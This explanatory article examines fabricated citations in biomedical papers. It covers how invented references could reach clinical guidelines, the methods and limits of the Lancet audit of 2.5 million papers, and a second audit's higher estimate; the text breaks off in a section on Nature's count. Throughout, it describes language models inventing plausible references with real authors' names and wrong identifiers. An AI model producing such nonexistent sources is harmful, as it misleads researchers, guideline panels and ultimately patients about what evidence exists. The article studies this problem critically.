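# Fabricated AI citations in review articles that shape clinical guidelines

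## How a study cited in a review reaches a clinical guideline

A growing number of medical papers cite studies that do not exist. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta traced this growth by auditing 2.5 million biomedical papers in *Fabricated citations*, which The Lancet published in May 2026. The lead author, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, warned CBS News that such references "will end up in those guidelines" that doctors follow, according to RTTNews' *Study Finds Sharp Rise In Fake References In Medical Research Papers*.

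A clinical guideline is a document in which a medical society or public body recommends how to diagnose or treat patients. Its authors cannot read every study on a disease, so they rely on review articles, in which other researchers have summarised the studies. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the audit found a rate of invented references 57% higher in reviews than in other papers. The fear is that an invented study could pass from a review into a guideline and then influence a doctor's decision. Whether it can depends on how people handle the reference at each step, and only some steps involve opening the paper.

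### What makes a reference fabricated

Topaz and colleagues call a reference fabricated when its claimed title corresponds to no existing publication, regardless of who or what invented it. A large language model (LLM), an AI system such as ChatGPT that generates text, can produce such a reference the same way it produces any other sentence, with correct formatting, the names of real researchers and a believable year. Dishonest authors can also pad a manuscript with invented references, as can paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship or ready-made papers. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) presents the hypothesis that people rarely make up citations unaided, but the reference itself does not show how it was invented.

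Unlike a fabricated citation, a reference error involves a real publication but gets details wrong, such as the year, an author, or the identifier (a number, such as a DOI or PubMed ID, that points to one publication). Topaz and colleagues give the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". No paper has that title, but a real one with a much longer title covers the same subject in people with intellectual disabilities. Someone probably shortened the title, and a reader can still find the study.

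A citation can also identify a real paper correctly but attribute to it a claim it does not contain. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations contain errors and 8.0% contain serious ones, with no improvement since the 1980s. In one of their examples, authors stated that memory span stays intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition.

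A misquoted paper and an invented one do the same damage when a reader trusts the citing sentence without looking up the source. A reader who does look can examine the misquoted paper's methods and results, but the invented paper has no text.

### Reviews and guideline panels

A narrative review summarises research on a topic without a fixed, reported method for finding and selecting studies. *Narrative Reviews in Contemporary Medical Literature* (2026) describes it as the most common type of review in peer-reviewed medical journals. An earlier paper, *A survey of prevalence of narrative and systematic reviews*, found that 200 of 275 reviews from five major medical journals were narrative, including all of those from the New England Journal of Medicine.

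In a systematic review, the authors find, select and appraise studies using a method they state in advance. Lunny, Ramasubbu and colleagues (2021), in *Over half of clinical practice guidelines use non-systematic methods to inform recommendations*, set minimum requirements: a precise question, written criteria for which studies count, a reported search of at least two databases, and a description of how the authors chose among the search results. Many systematic reviews also contain a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate.

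Guideline development follows much the same steps as a systematic review. In the usual sequence, as Lunny and colleagues describe it, an organisation convenes a working group, deals with its members' conflicts of interest and settles the clinical questions. The group, or a team working for it, then searches the literature, extracts data, judges each study's risk of bias, combines the findings and rates how certain they are. It can run its own systematic review or use existing ones. The panel then writes recommendations, weighing benefits, harms, costs and what patients want.

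Many panels rate the certainty of evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) explains for newcomers. The panel first specifies the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes its question covers. It then rates the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. *Co-produced evidence-based recommendations for cascade screening and secondary prevention*, a 2026 document on relatives of people with thoracic aortic disease, records how a working group did this. Evidence from randomised trials started at high and observational evidence at low. The group marked evidence down for risk of bias, inconsistent results, poor fit with the question, imprecision, or signs that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. It marked observational evidence up for a large effect, for a response that grew with the dose,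 or where plausible confounding justified it. None of these criteria concerns whether a study exists, which a rater with the paper open has no reason to question.

The rating limits how strong a recommendation the panel may make. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a strong recommendation generally needs evidence of high or moderate certainty, and weaker evidence should lead to a conditional one. Panels are less strict in practice. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) in one suite of national guidelines were based on low or very low certainty evidence, or on no studies at all.

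The panel also writes explanatory text around the recommendations, covering how common the disease is, why a test comes at a certain point, and what happens without treatment. This text has references too, but the panel may collect them differently. The German throat cancer guideline *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma* states that, for recommendations based on expert consensus, nobody ran a systematic search and the experts themselves chose the studies cited in the background text.

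### Three routes for one invented study

In a hypothetical example, a guideline says, "Adults who start drug A should have a kidney test after two weeks, because about one in ten develops kidney injury by then." The figure comes from a narrative review whose author let an LLM draft a paragraph. The LLM produced the figure and cited a 2024 study of 900 patients that does not exist. The fabricated study could affect patients through a data route, a claim route or a search route.

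On the data route, a study's numbers enter a meta-analysis. Say a team wants to pool every study that measured kidney injury in the first two weeks on drug A. In the common inverse-variance method, the pooled estimate is a weighted average,

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2}$$

where *y* is the result of study *i* and *s* its standard error, so that more precise studies count for more. Two real studies, one with an injury rate of 4% (standard error 1 percentage point) and one with 6% (standard error 2), give a pooled rate of 4.4%. To add the 900-patient study, somebody must supply its *y* and its *s*, and a reference contains neither.

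Reviewers need much more than those two numbers. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of the systematic review organisation Cochrane, lists what to take from each report: the design, how the researchers recruited patients, doses, how and when they measured each outcome, how many people they analysed and how many dropped out. Most of this information comes from journal articles. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* requires at least two people to extract the outcome data independently, and requires reviewers to compare the numbers in their review with those in the original study. Two people would therefore look for the 900-patient study and fail to obtain it.

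This is why a study that does not exist usually cannot reach a guideline through data extraction. Anyone filling in an extraction form will at least learn that the paper cannot be obtained. Topaz's statement in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, that a guideline developer has no way of knowing the evidence is not there, therefore goes too far for this route.

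A fabricated study can still get through. A hurried team might copy "10% of 900 patients" from the narrative review instead of the original study. With a standard error of 1 point, the invented study would take 44% of the weight and raise the pooled rate from 4.4% to 6.9%. Cochrane's check against the original study should catch this, but many reviewers do not follow Cochrane's rules. Overviews, which are reviews of other reviews, normally rely on other people's summaries. Conference abstracts are another weak point. Li and colleagues warn that they contain little about a study's design, so a reviewer who expects few details may not be suspicious when there are almost none. All of these routes require somebody to skip a step. A fraudulent trial published in a journal can get through even if nobody does, because it has a full text and tables of results. Retracted trials have entered meta-analyses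 this way.

The claim route involves no data extraction form. A panel member who wants a reason for testing at two weeks can find the sentence about one patient in ten in the narrative review and repeat it in the explanatory text, without needing the study's standard error or methods section. In the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, Laura-Maria Peltonen, a co-author of the Lancet audit, says that people who write guidelines and systematic reviews assume every cited study exists and is trustworthy. Systematic reviews are vulnerable in the same way as guidelines, because their introductions and discussions contain many sentences from which no one extracts data.

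If the panel member copies the invented reference into the guideline, a checker could find it there. Citing the review instead is what Baethge and Jergas call a secondary quotation, and these made up 5.3% of quotations in the 18 studies that counted them. Every entry in the guideline's reference list is then a real publication, and a checker would have to go through the review's own references to discover that the one-in-ten figure came from a study that doesn't exist.

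Guidelines often cite even reviews designed to supply data only to support statements in the text. *The impact of Cochrane Reviews that apply network meta-analysis in clinical guidelines* covers 89 guidelines that cited a Cochrane network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once. In 27 of them, the panel had commissioned the review or used it as the evidence for a recommendation. Another 24 cited one in the text surrounding a recommendation, and 23 cited one without making any recommendation from it.

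The search route begins when a reviewer reads a reference list to find studies that a database search missed. Briscoe, Bethel and Rogers (2019), in *Conduct and reporting of citation searching in Cochrane systematic reviews*, explain that Cochrane requires reviewers to check the reference lists of included studies and of relevant earlier systematic reviews. They found this practice in 172 of 198 Cochrane reviews (87%), and they cite a study of 300 systematic reviews in which 81% reported it. A team working on drug A that also reads narrative reviews would come across the 900-patient study and think it ideal, because an LLM wrote its title to fit the question closely.

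The team then asks a library for the paper, and the library cannot find it. Systematic reviewers publish a flow diagram of how many reports they found, screened and kept, and the standard PRISMA 2020 version has a box for reports not retrieved. Rethlefsen and Page (2022), in *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S*, advise authors to count there every report they could not get, whatever the reason, and mention inaccessible journals, broken links and authors who do not reply. A study that never existed would be counted in the same box. The number of missing reports can be large. In *The effects of aquatic interventions on emotional and behavioral outcomes in children*, a 2026 systematic review, the reviewers could not obtain 35 of 134 reports despite interlibrary loans and letters to the researchers. They listed all 35 and warned that the missing evidence might affect their findings. Nothing suggests that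 any of those reports was invented, but an invented one would look no different, and readers would assume that it existed.

A fabricated reference can remain in use even after a request for the article fails. *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* (Ojala, 2026) reports that librarians still receive requests for articles that do not exist. Invented citations also turn up in Google Scholar, so a searcher who checks there may be wrongly reassured. Searchers who ask a chatbot can get a fabricated citation without reading a contaminated review. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026), every AI tool but one returned citations to papers that do not exist. A reference found this way usually fails at extraction, but the team can still mention it in its introduction, which puts it back on the claim route.

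### What guidelines cite

How exposed guidelines are to the claim route depends partly on how often they use narrative reviews. Lunny and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 treatment guidelines from 2017 and 2018, of which 44 cited reviews in support of recommendations. They counted 249 reviews behind 128 recommendations, and 190 of the reviews (76%) were systematic. Of the other 59, 30 (12% of the total) also did no statistical pooling, which makes them the closest to narrative reviews. So the recommendations did not rest mainly on narrative reviews. The count excludes the guidelines' explanatory text, where the share of narrative reviews could well be higher, and it predates ChatGPT.

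Trials seem to reach guidelines mainly through systematic reviews. *Investigator initiated trials versus industry sponsored trials* followed 691 trials and found 178 in guidelines. Guideline authors cited a systematic review containing the trial in 69% of those cases and the trial's own results article in 58%, with some trials cited both ways.

Only 17 of the 50 guidelines in Lunny and colleagues' sample met the minimum for a systematic process, and the true share is probably lower because the sample excluded 47 guidelines that had no methods section. Panels had planned to include reviews in 29 guidelines but assessed the quality of those reviews in only six. *Analysis of the Status and Trends of Chinese Clinical Practice Guideline Development* covers 2,654 guidelines from 2010 to 2020. Only 7.65% of them were based on full literature searches, about a third drew recommendations from systematic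 reviews, and 298 had no references.

Cardiology has some of the most influential guidelines in medicine. In *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) reviewed 76 of them from 2013 to 2024, containing nearly 11,000 recommendations. Fourteen per cent of the recommendations had the top level of evidence, meaning several randomised trials or one large one. Forty-six per cent had level C, which Gomes and colleagues equate with expert opinion. That is a little harsh, because the European society's own definition, quoted in *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines*, also includes small studies, retrospective studies and registries. Of the 47 European guidelines, 45 declared no systematic search, while 27 of the 29 American ones described theirs.

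Other specialties look similar. The infectious disease study found 32 guidelines that allowed expert opinion, and 448 of their 1,465 recommendations (about 30%) were based on it or had an evidence grade that includes it. *Scientific evidence underlying the American College of Gastroenterology’s clinical practice guidelines* rated the support for 693 of 1,328 recommendations (52%) as low.

These percentages don't measure the share of recommendations that an invented study could corrupt. References get the least scrutiny when a panel relies on its own judgement, but the recommendation may also depend on them the least. Kidney specialists who already test patients at two weeks out of habit would recommend the test without a reference. The invented study changed how doctors treat people if its one-in-ten figure persuaded a divided panel, but it changed only the stated reason if someone added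 the figure after the panel had decided. A doctor reading the guideline cannot tell which happened.

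## The Lancet audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers

The audit grew out of an invented reference in one of Topaz's own manuscripts. He told Lin (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese business newspaper, that he had used an AI chat tool to polish a journal commentary and had checked the citations because he knew these tools make up references. He missed a fabricated one that the tool had inserted. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that several layers of peer review also missed it before an editor caught it. Topaz told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, that he felt deeply embarrassed and wondered how people who don't study AI were faring.

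The audit needed a very large sample because most papers contain no invented references. At the rate it found for 2023, a sample of 1,000 papers would probably have contained no invented references.

### From 125.6 million references to 4,046

The audit covered every paper from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the Open Access subset of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free full-text archive. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives the exact total as 2,471,758 papers with 125,615,773 references.

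The archive stores each paper as a structured file with a separate entry for each reference, often including an identifier. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the team kept the 97.1 million references with a PubMed ID and dropped the other 23%. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), a comparison of recent audits and checking tools, describes the 97.1 million as references with a DOI or a PubMed ID. Practical Neurology gives the same description as HealthDay, so the count probably includes only references with a PubMed ID.

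For each of these references, software used PubMed and Crossref, a registry of DOIs, to look up the paper that the identifier belongs to. It then scored how closely the text of that record matched the reference, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains. In the drug A example, the invented kidney study might carry the PubMed ID of a paper about dental braces. The software would flag the reference because the two titles have nothing in common.

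A mismatch alone is weak evidence of fabrication, since authors shorten titles and people mistype numbers. Topaz told Lin that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. If the software had wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications the team reported. The team therefore ran the flagged references through a series of filters, including an LLM that separated likely fabrications from formatting differences such as abbreviated titles.

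The team then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. They classified a reference as an error if its title appeared in any of these sources, and as fabricated if it appeared in none. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked.

According to CIDRAP's figures, 2,564 of the affected papers (91%) had one or two fabricated references, and the other 246 had three or more. Those 246 papers must contain between 18% and 37% of all the fabricated references, depending on how many of the others had two. One surgical paper had 18 fabricated references.

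### False alarms and missed fabrications

Human reviewers checked a sample of the results and found a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of the flagged references were fabricated. At that rate, about 3,680 of the 4,046 flagged references should be fabrications and about 360 should be false alarms. Some of the false alarms could be real works that none of the four databases lists, a possibility that Badalova and Mayr raise about audits of this kind.

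Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, notes in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the team validated its approach on 500 records but left out considerable detail about its methods. She would put less weight on the headline number than on how the team designed the AI system, corrected its errors and made the process reproducible. Topaz partly answers this in ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), where he says the core of the method is a yes-or-no check of whether a paper exists, using databases that cover more than 250 million works and no AI judgement.

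That is a fair description of the last step, and it makes it unlikely that the LLM wrongly labelled thousands of real references as fabricated. But the LLM also filtered out references before that step. If it classified an invented title as a clumsy abbreviation of a real one, nobody searched for that title, and the error would not affect the 91% precision.

Measuring such misses requires estimating recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system flags. The team didn't do this, which Practical Neurology lists among the limitations. There are good reasons to think recall was low.

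The method can only catch an invented reference that carries another paper's identifier. A later paper, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes the flagged references as nonexistent titles and authors with identifiers that lead to unrelated papers. An invented reference without a PubMed ID would be among the 28.5 million references the audit set aside. That group also includes many legitimate references to books, reports and journals outside PubMed, so its size is a poor indicator of how many fabrications it contains.

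A reader commenting under the Retraction Watch article says that few journals ask authors for PubMed IDs, so publishers or the archive probably add most of them afterwards with matching software. If so, the audit mainly caught invented references that the software wrongly matched to real papers, and would have missed those it correctly left unmatched. The commenter offers no data on how often this happens, and LLMs do produce wrong identifiers themselves. One model that Topaz and Zhang's team tested gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the PubMed ID of an orthodontics paper. Still, a change in matching software could raise or lower the count, and so distort the trend, without any change in how people write.

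The audit probably missed some fabrications too because it searched Google Scholar. Aaron Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traces a nonexistent education paper with a Google Scholar entry that the site had generated from other people's reference lists. If an invented medical study had a similar entry, the audit could have counted it as real.

These 2.5 million papers therefore very likely contain more than 4,046 fabricated references, even after false alarms are subtracted, but the audit can't establish how many more.

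### The rise since 2023

News reports give the growth either as the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers or as the share of papers with at least one, and the two are easy to confuse. A paper with 18 fabricated references counts 18 times in the first measure and once in the second.

| Period | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 4.0 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) |
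| 2025 | 51.3 (fourth quarter) | 1 in 458 (21.8 per 10,000, whole year) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 56.9 | 1 in 277 (36.1 per 10,000) |

The "more than 12-fold" increase in most headlines matches the rate of fabricated references, which rose from 4.0 to 51.3 by the end of 2025 and had grown 14-fold by early 2026. The share of papers affected grew about tenfold. The rate of fabricated references grew faster because affected papers now contain more of them each, roughly 1.6 in early 2026 compared with 1.1 in 2023.

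The last row covers only seven weeks, but if papers entered the archive at the average pace of the whole period, those weeks include about 106,000 papers, about 380 of them affected. That is too many for the figure to be due to chance.

The roughly 360 false alarms are too few to have produced the trend. If they were spread evenly over the 2.5 million papers, there would be about 1.5 per 10,000 papers in every period. Subtracting them would lower the 2023 rate from 4.0 to 2.5 and the early 2026 rate from 56.9 to 55.4, making the increase about 22-fold instead of 14-fold. More than a third of the 2023 flags would then be wrong, but only about 3% of the latest ones. An even spread is plausible if the false alarms are mostly obscure real works, which authors presumably cited as often in 2023 as in 2026. If false alarms were instead 9% of the flags in every period, the increase would stay at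 14-fold. They would exaggerate the growth only if they made up a larger share of the later flags, and even if all of them came after 2023, removing them would cut the later counts by about a tenth.

The increase in flagged references is real. Its cause is less certain, and the audit could not determine who or what wrote any particular reference. The team's case for LLMs relies on timing. LLMs became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. The team argues that papers written with LLMs would therefore appear from mid-2024, when the rate began to rise sharply.

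The dates fit less neatly than that. A paper submitted soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have come out by the middle of 2023, when the rate was still flat. The publication lag leads to mid-2024 only if it starts at the end of 2023. The explanation is still a good one, because researchers may well have needed a year to start using chatbots for reference lists, and they need time to write a paper before they submit it. But the lag is flexible enough to fit a range of dates.

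The Lancet audit lists two possible contributors besides LLMs, more activity by paper mills and changes in which journals the archive indexes. It found signs of a paper mill in a single surgical journal, where the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in 2025. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines and gut bacteria. Paper mills are hardly a rival explanation to LLMs, since a business that sells manuscripts has good reason to write them with a chatbot. Topaz told Lin that the causes compound each other, because invented references from either source get published when journals don't check.

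Indexing changes can probably explain only a small part of the growth. If the archive took in more papers from journals with high rates of fabricated citations, the average rate would rise even if no author changed their habits. According to Retraction Watch, the team's website describes one publisher with more than 14 times the rate of the most selective journals. But for the mix of journals to explain a 14-fold rise on its own, the archive would have had to switch almost completely from the publishers with the lowest rates to those with the highest within three years.

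Topaz and Zhang's later study offers a little more evidence on the cause. They took 50 published passages that cited a fabricated reference, removed the reference and asked 26 LLMs to supply one. When the models invented a reference, it was usually different from the published one. The researchers consider this consistent with models making up a new reference each time rather than repeating fakes already in circulation. The result doesn't show that an LLM wrote the published fabrications.

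### Reviews against other papers

The audit's link to clinical guidelines rests on one comparison, between review articles and all other papers. The rate for reviews was 16.7 per 10,000 papers, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other papers. The published accounts call this measure a "fabrication rate", and Lin's interview presents it as the number of invented citations per 10,000 papers.

The totals suggest otherwise. Over the whole period there were 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. If 16.7 and 10.6 were in the same unit, their weighted average would have to come to 16.4, and 95% of the papers in the archive would have to be reviews. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference was 11.37 per 10,000. With *r* as the proportion of reviews,

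$$16.7\,r + 10.6\,(1 - r) = 11.37,$$

which gives *r* ≈ 0.126, or about one paper in eight. That is a believable figure. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), which examined another large set of biomedical papers, found that reviews made up 12% of those that cite no retracted work. So 16.7 per 10,000 is almost certainly the share of reviews affected, about one in 600.

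By the same arithmetic, around 520 reviews and about 2,290 other papers were affected, so more than four in five papers with a fabricated reference were not reviews. These counts are too large for chance to explain the 57% gap (95% interval roughly 43% to 73%). The rates are averages over three years. If the gap was still 57% in early 2026, about one new review in 190 was affected at that point.

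Reviews have longer reference lists than other papers, and a longer list has more chances to include a fabrication, so the higher rate per review doesn't mean that each reference is more likely to be invented. The papers in the audit had an average of 39 references with a PubMed ID. If reviews had twice as many as other papers, or about 70 against 35, there would be 24 affected reviews per million references in reviews and 30 affected papers per million references in other papers. The two rates would be about equal if reviews had lists 57% longer. False alarms would also occur more often in longer lists, which would inflate the gap per paper.

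The rate per paper matters when a guideline panel relies on a whole review. If a panel member takes only one sentence and its citation from the review, the rate per reference matters instead, and the audit gives no reason to think that this rate is higher in reviews than in other papers.

Topaz gave Lin two reasons why reviews are so exposed. Their reference lists are long, so an invented entry is harder to notice. Writing a review also means summarising a large literature, which is the task researchers most often use AI for and one that readily produces invented references. The second reason is plausible, but it implies that reviews have a higher rate of fabrication per reference. If their reference lists are about twice as long as those of other papers, the rate per reference is no higher. Testing the second reason would require counts per reference and, ideally, a record of which authors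 had used AI.

The published accounts mention no adjustment for journal or year either. Topaz declined to give Retraction Watch the rates of individual publishers because comparing them would mislead without adjusting for the volume and type of papers each one publishes. Comparing paper types without adjusting for publisher has the same problem. If the large open access publishers, where he says the fabrications are concentrated, also publish a disproportionate number of reviews, differences between publishers explain part of the 57%.

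The accounts also group all reviews together, although narrative and systematic reviews inform guidelines differently. The only count of systematic reviews is third-hand. Mind Matters' *Bogus AI-gen citations are multiplying rapidly in research*, which relies on an academic's summary of the findings, mentions 79 systematic reviews and 28 clinical-trial studies. If that is correct, systematic reviews were about 15% of the affected reviews, and most of the rest were presumably narrative. Calculating the rate among systematic reviews would also require the total number of them in the archive.

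### The dispute over retraction

The Lancet published the audit with a comment by Howard Bauchner, a former editor of the medical journal JAMA, and Frederick Rivara, a former editor of JAMA Pediatrics. They consider the trend very disturbing and hold authors responsible for everything in their papers, including the references. They want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, and argue that the threat of retraction might make authors check their references more carefully.

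David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that whether to retract a paper should depend on the reference's role in it. Topaz agrees. He would retract a paper when the invented references are central to its conclusions, but he thinks a correction is more proportionate for one or two incidental ones, many of which are probably honest mistakes. Journals couldn't apply any rule directly to the audit's list, because its precision was 91%, meaning some 250 of the 2,810 papers might contain nothing fabricated. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers.

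Mohammad Hosseini, an AI ethics researcher at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it gives a passing reference the same weight as one that supports a paper's main finding. He considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations to real papers a bigger problem. Baethge and Jergas's estimate that 8% of quotations contain serious errors supports his view, since it makes serious misquotation nearly 2,000 times as common as the fabricated references in the audit. Even if the audit missed nine out of ten fabrications, misquotation would still be almost 200 times as common. However, fabrication has grown much faster than quotation errors, which have stayed level for decades.

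Flemyng and Hosseini made their criticisms to a journalist, and no formal reply or correction to the letter appears to have followed in The Lancet. Sabine Kleinert, the deputy editor who oversees research integrity at the Lancet journals, discussed the audit with Lin in July 2026 for *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (2026) and mentioned neither. Topaz's wording has become slightly more cautious. His team's September paper on 26 LLMs calls the references it flagged "suspected fabrications".

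## A second audit that found far more invented references

The Lancet audit skipped every reference without a PubMed ID, so it probably missed most of the invented ones. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs no identifiers. They estimate that 0.27% of the references in PubMed Central papers from August 2025 were invented, or about one in 370. The Lancet audit's rate for the last quarter of 2025 works out to about one in 7,700.

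Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections, going back to January 2020. Three of the collections are preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth is a random 10% sample of PubMed Central's open access papers, excluding the archive's preprints, and contains 374,807 papers with 19.2 million references.

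### Counting the excess

A title that appears in no database may be invented, but it may also be an obscure real work, a translated title or a reference that software has split in the wrong place. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found 30 hallucinated references, but most of the suspicious-looking references were real works with mismatched details or ordinary irregularities. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how far the share of untraceable references has risen since LLMs became available, instead of trying to decide which individual references are invented.

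To check the invented 900-patient study of drug A, their software would extract the title and look for it in an index built from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another open catalogue of scholarly works. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, sets out fairly lenient matching rules. Two titles match if they differ by no more than three characters, if the differences add up to at most a tenth of their combined length, or if the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one. This step matched 95.1% of references, but it would not match the invented study.

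An LLM, GPT-4o-mini, then removes unmatched references to news articles, government reports and other non-academic documents. It extracts the remaining titles again in case the software garbled them the first time. After a second search of the index, 1.54% of references remained unmatched.

The team searches Google Scholar last. They accept a reference as real if they find a record of the paper itself, or if at least three other records cite it or contain its title. They require three because Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for an invented work from the one paper that cites it. The kidney study would stay unmatched because only the narrative review that introduced it cites it.

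From 2020 to late 2022 the share of unmatched references was fairly stable, and Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the normal rate of errors and gaps in the databases. They estimate the increase since then with a regression, which in simplified notation is

$$U_{ijt} = \alpha + \epsilon_t + \gamma_j + \eta_{ijt}$$

where *U* is 1 if reference *i*, to a work in journal *j*, is unmatched in month *t*, and 0 if it is matched. The constant *α* sets the starting level, *γ* allows for some journals being harder to trace than others, and *η* is the error term. The result they want is *ε*, the rise in the probability of an unmatched reference since November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Multiplying *ε* by the number of references in a month gives the estimated number of invented ones.

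The team estimates that there were 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central in August 2025, 3,353 in arXiv, 767 in SSRN and 478 in bioRxiv. The PubMed Central figure must refer to the whole open access collection rather than the 10% sample, because at a rate of 0.27% it works out to about three million references a month, roughly ten times what the sample contains. For all of 2025, the team estimates 146,932 across the four collections. Their data end in August, so the figures for the last four months are projections that assume growth continued exponentially.

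The rise became steepest in mid-2024, as in the Lancet audit, but this was also true in the preprint collections. That is hard to reconcile with the Lancet team's explanation of the date, which relies on the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a submission. Preprints appear within days, so invented references should have started to climb there months before they did in journals. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that invented references multiplied once chatbots gained search functions and could compile citations automatically.

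They also have evidence besides timing that LLMs played a role. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of invented references was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same held for individual papers. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and arXiv contains few medical papers, but paper mills or changes in indexing would not obviously produce this pattern.

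### Why the two audits differ twentyfold

The Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025, and checked about 39 references per paper. That means about 0.013% of the references were fabricated, about a twentieth of the second audit's 0.27%. Both teams studied PubMed Central, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap.

Most of the gap probably comes from the missing identifiers. Inera makes software that adds PubMed IDs to references, and it says the software can find an ID only if PubMed indexes the cited work. An invented study should therefore have none. In a comment under Retraction Watch's article, a reader lists nine apparently invented references in one materials science paper, all with DOIs that lead nowhere. One is credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", and the other eight have similar pairs of common names. The Lancet method would have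 skipped all nine if the paper had been medical.

By a rough calculation, this could account for the whole difference. Ten thousand papers in the archive contain about 508,000 references. At 0.27%, about 1,370 of those would be invented, and the Lancet audit found 51. About 115,000 of the 508,000 have no PubMed ID. If the other 1,320 invented references were all in that group, they would make up a little over 1% of it. That is easy to believe, because PubMed covers most of the journals that medical authors cite, so a journal article without an ID is already a little unusual.

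Topaz and colleagues may have accepted entries that Google Scholar had generated from reference lists, which may widen the gap between the two audits. Zhao and colleagues required at least three records, which guards against this.

Zhao and colleagues may also have overcounted, which could explain some of the gap. Badalova and Mayr caution that no database lists some real works, and this applies to both audits. Subtracting the earlier level corrects for this only if authors cite such works at a steady rate. Papers from the most recent months may also cite works too new for the databases, although the Google Scholar search should find many of these.

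Reworded titles are a more serious concern. The Lancet team treated "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" as a clumsy reference to a real paper. Zhao and colleagues' matching rules would probably leave it unmatched because the real title is so much longer. People also shortened titles before 2022, so the baseline accounts for that, but it doesn't account for chatbots rephrasing real titles. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe such a case. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental paper had cited him for a work he didn't recognise. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference placed it in Nature and gave a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said the corrupted citation came from an LLM's suggestion.

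But overcounting can't explain a twentyfold difference. For the two audits to agree, about 95% of the excess would have to be references to real works. Zhao and colleagues had eight students search the web, without LLM tools, for 100 unmatched references from each collection. In all four collections, the share the students judged nonexistent matched the statistical estimate to within the margin of error. With samples of 100, that margin is up to about ten percentage points either way, which is wide but far too small to explain the difference between the audits.

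The method also misses some invented references. A made-up title that begins with "Acute kidney injury" can match a real paper titled "Acute kidney injury". The team excluded references without a title, which were 18.2% of the total. For PubMed Central, it also excluded references to journals that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, which would remove any study an LLM placed in a journal that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues think their total is very likely too low. The reworded titles make that less certain than they suggest, but the true rate in biomedical papers is probably much closer to their 0.27% than to the Lancet audit's 0.013%.

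### Nature's estimate

Naddaf and Quill's article for Nature reports a third count, which supports the higher figure. Their news team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software to publishers, on a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The sample covered all subjects and contained equal numbers from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The software compared each reference with scholarly databases and the web, then gave each publication a risk score based on how many serious problems it had and how typical they were of AI. To identify typical AI errors, the company had two AI models write 20,000 papers and recorded the citation errors in them.

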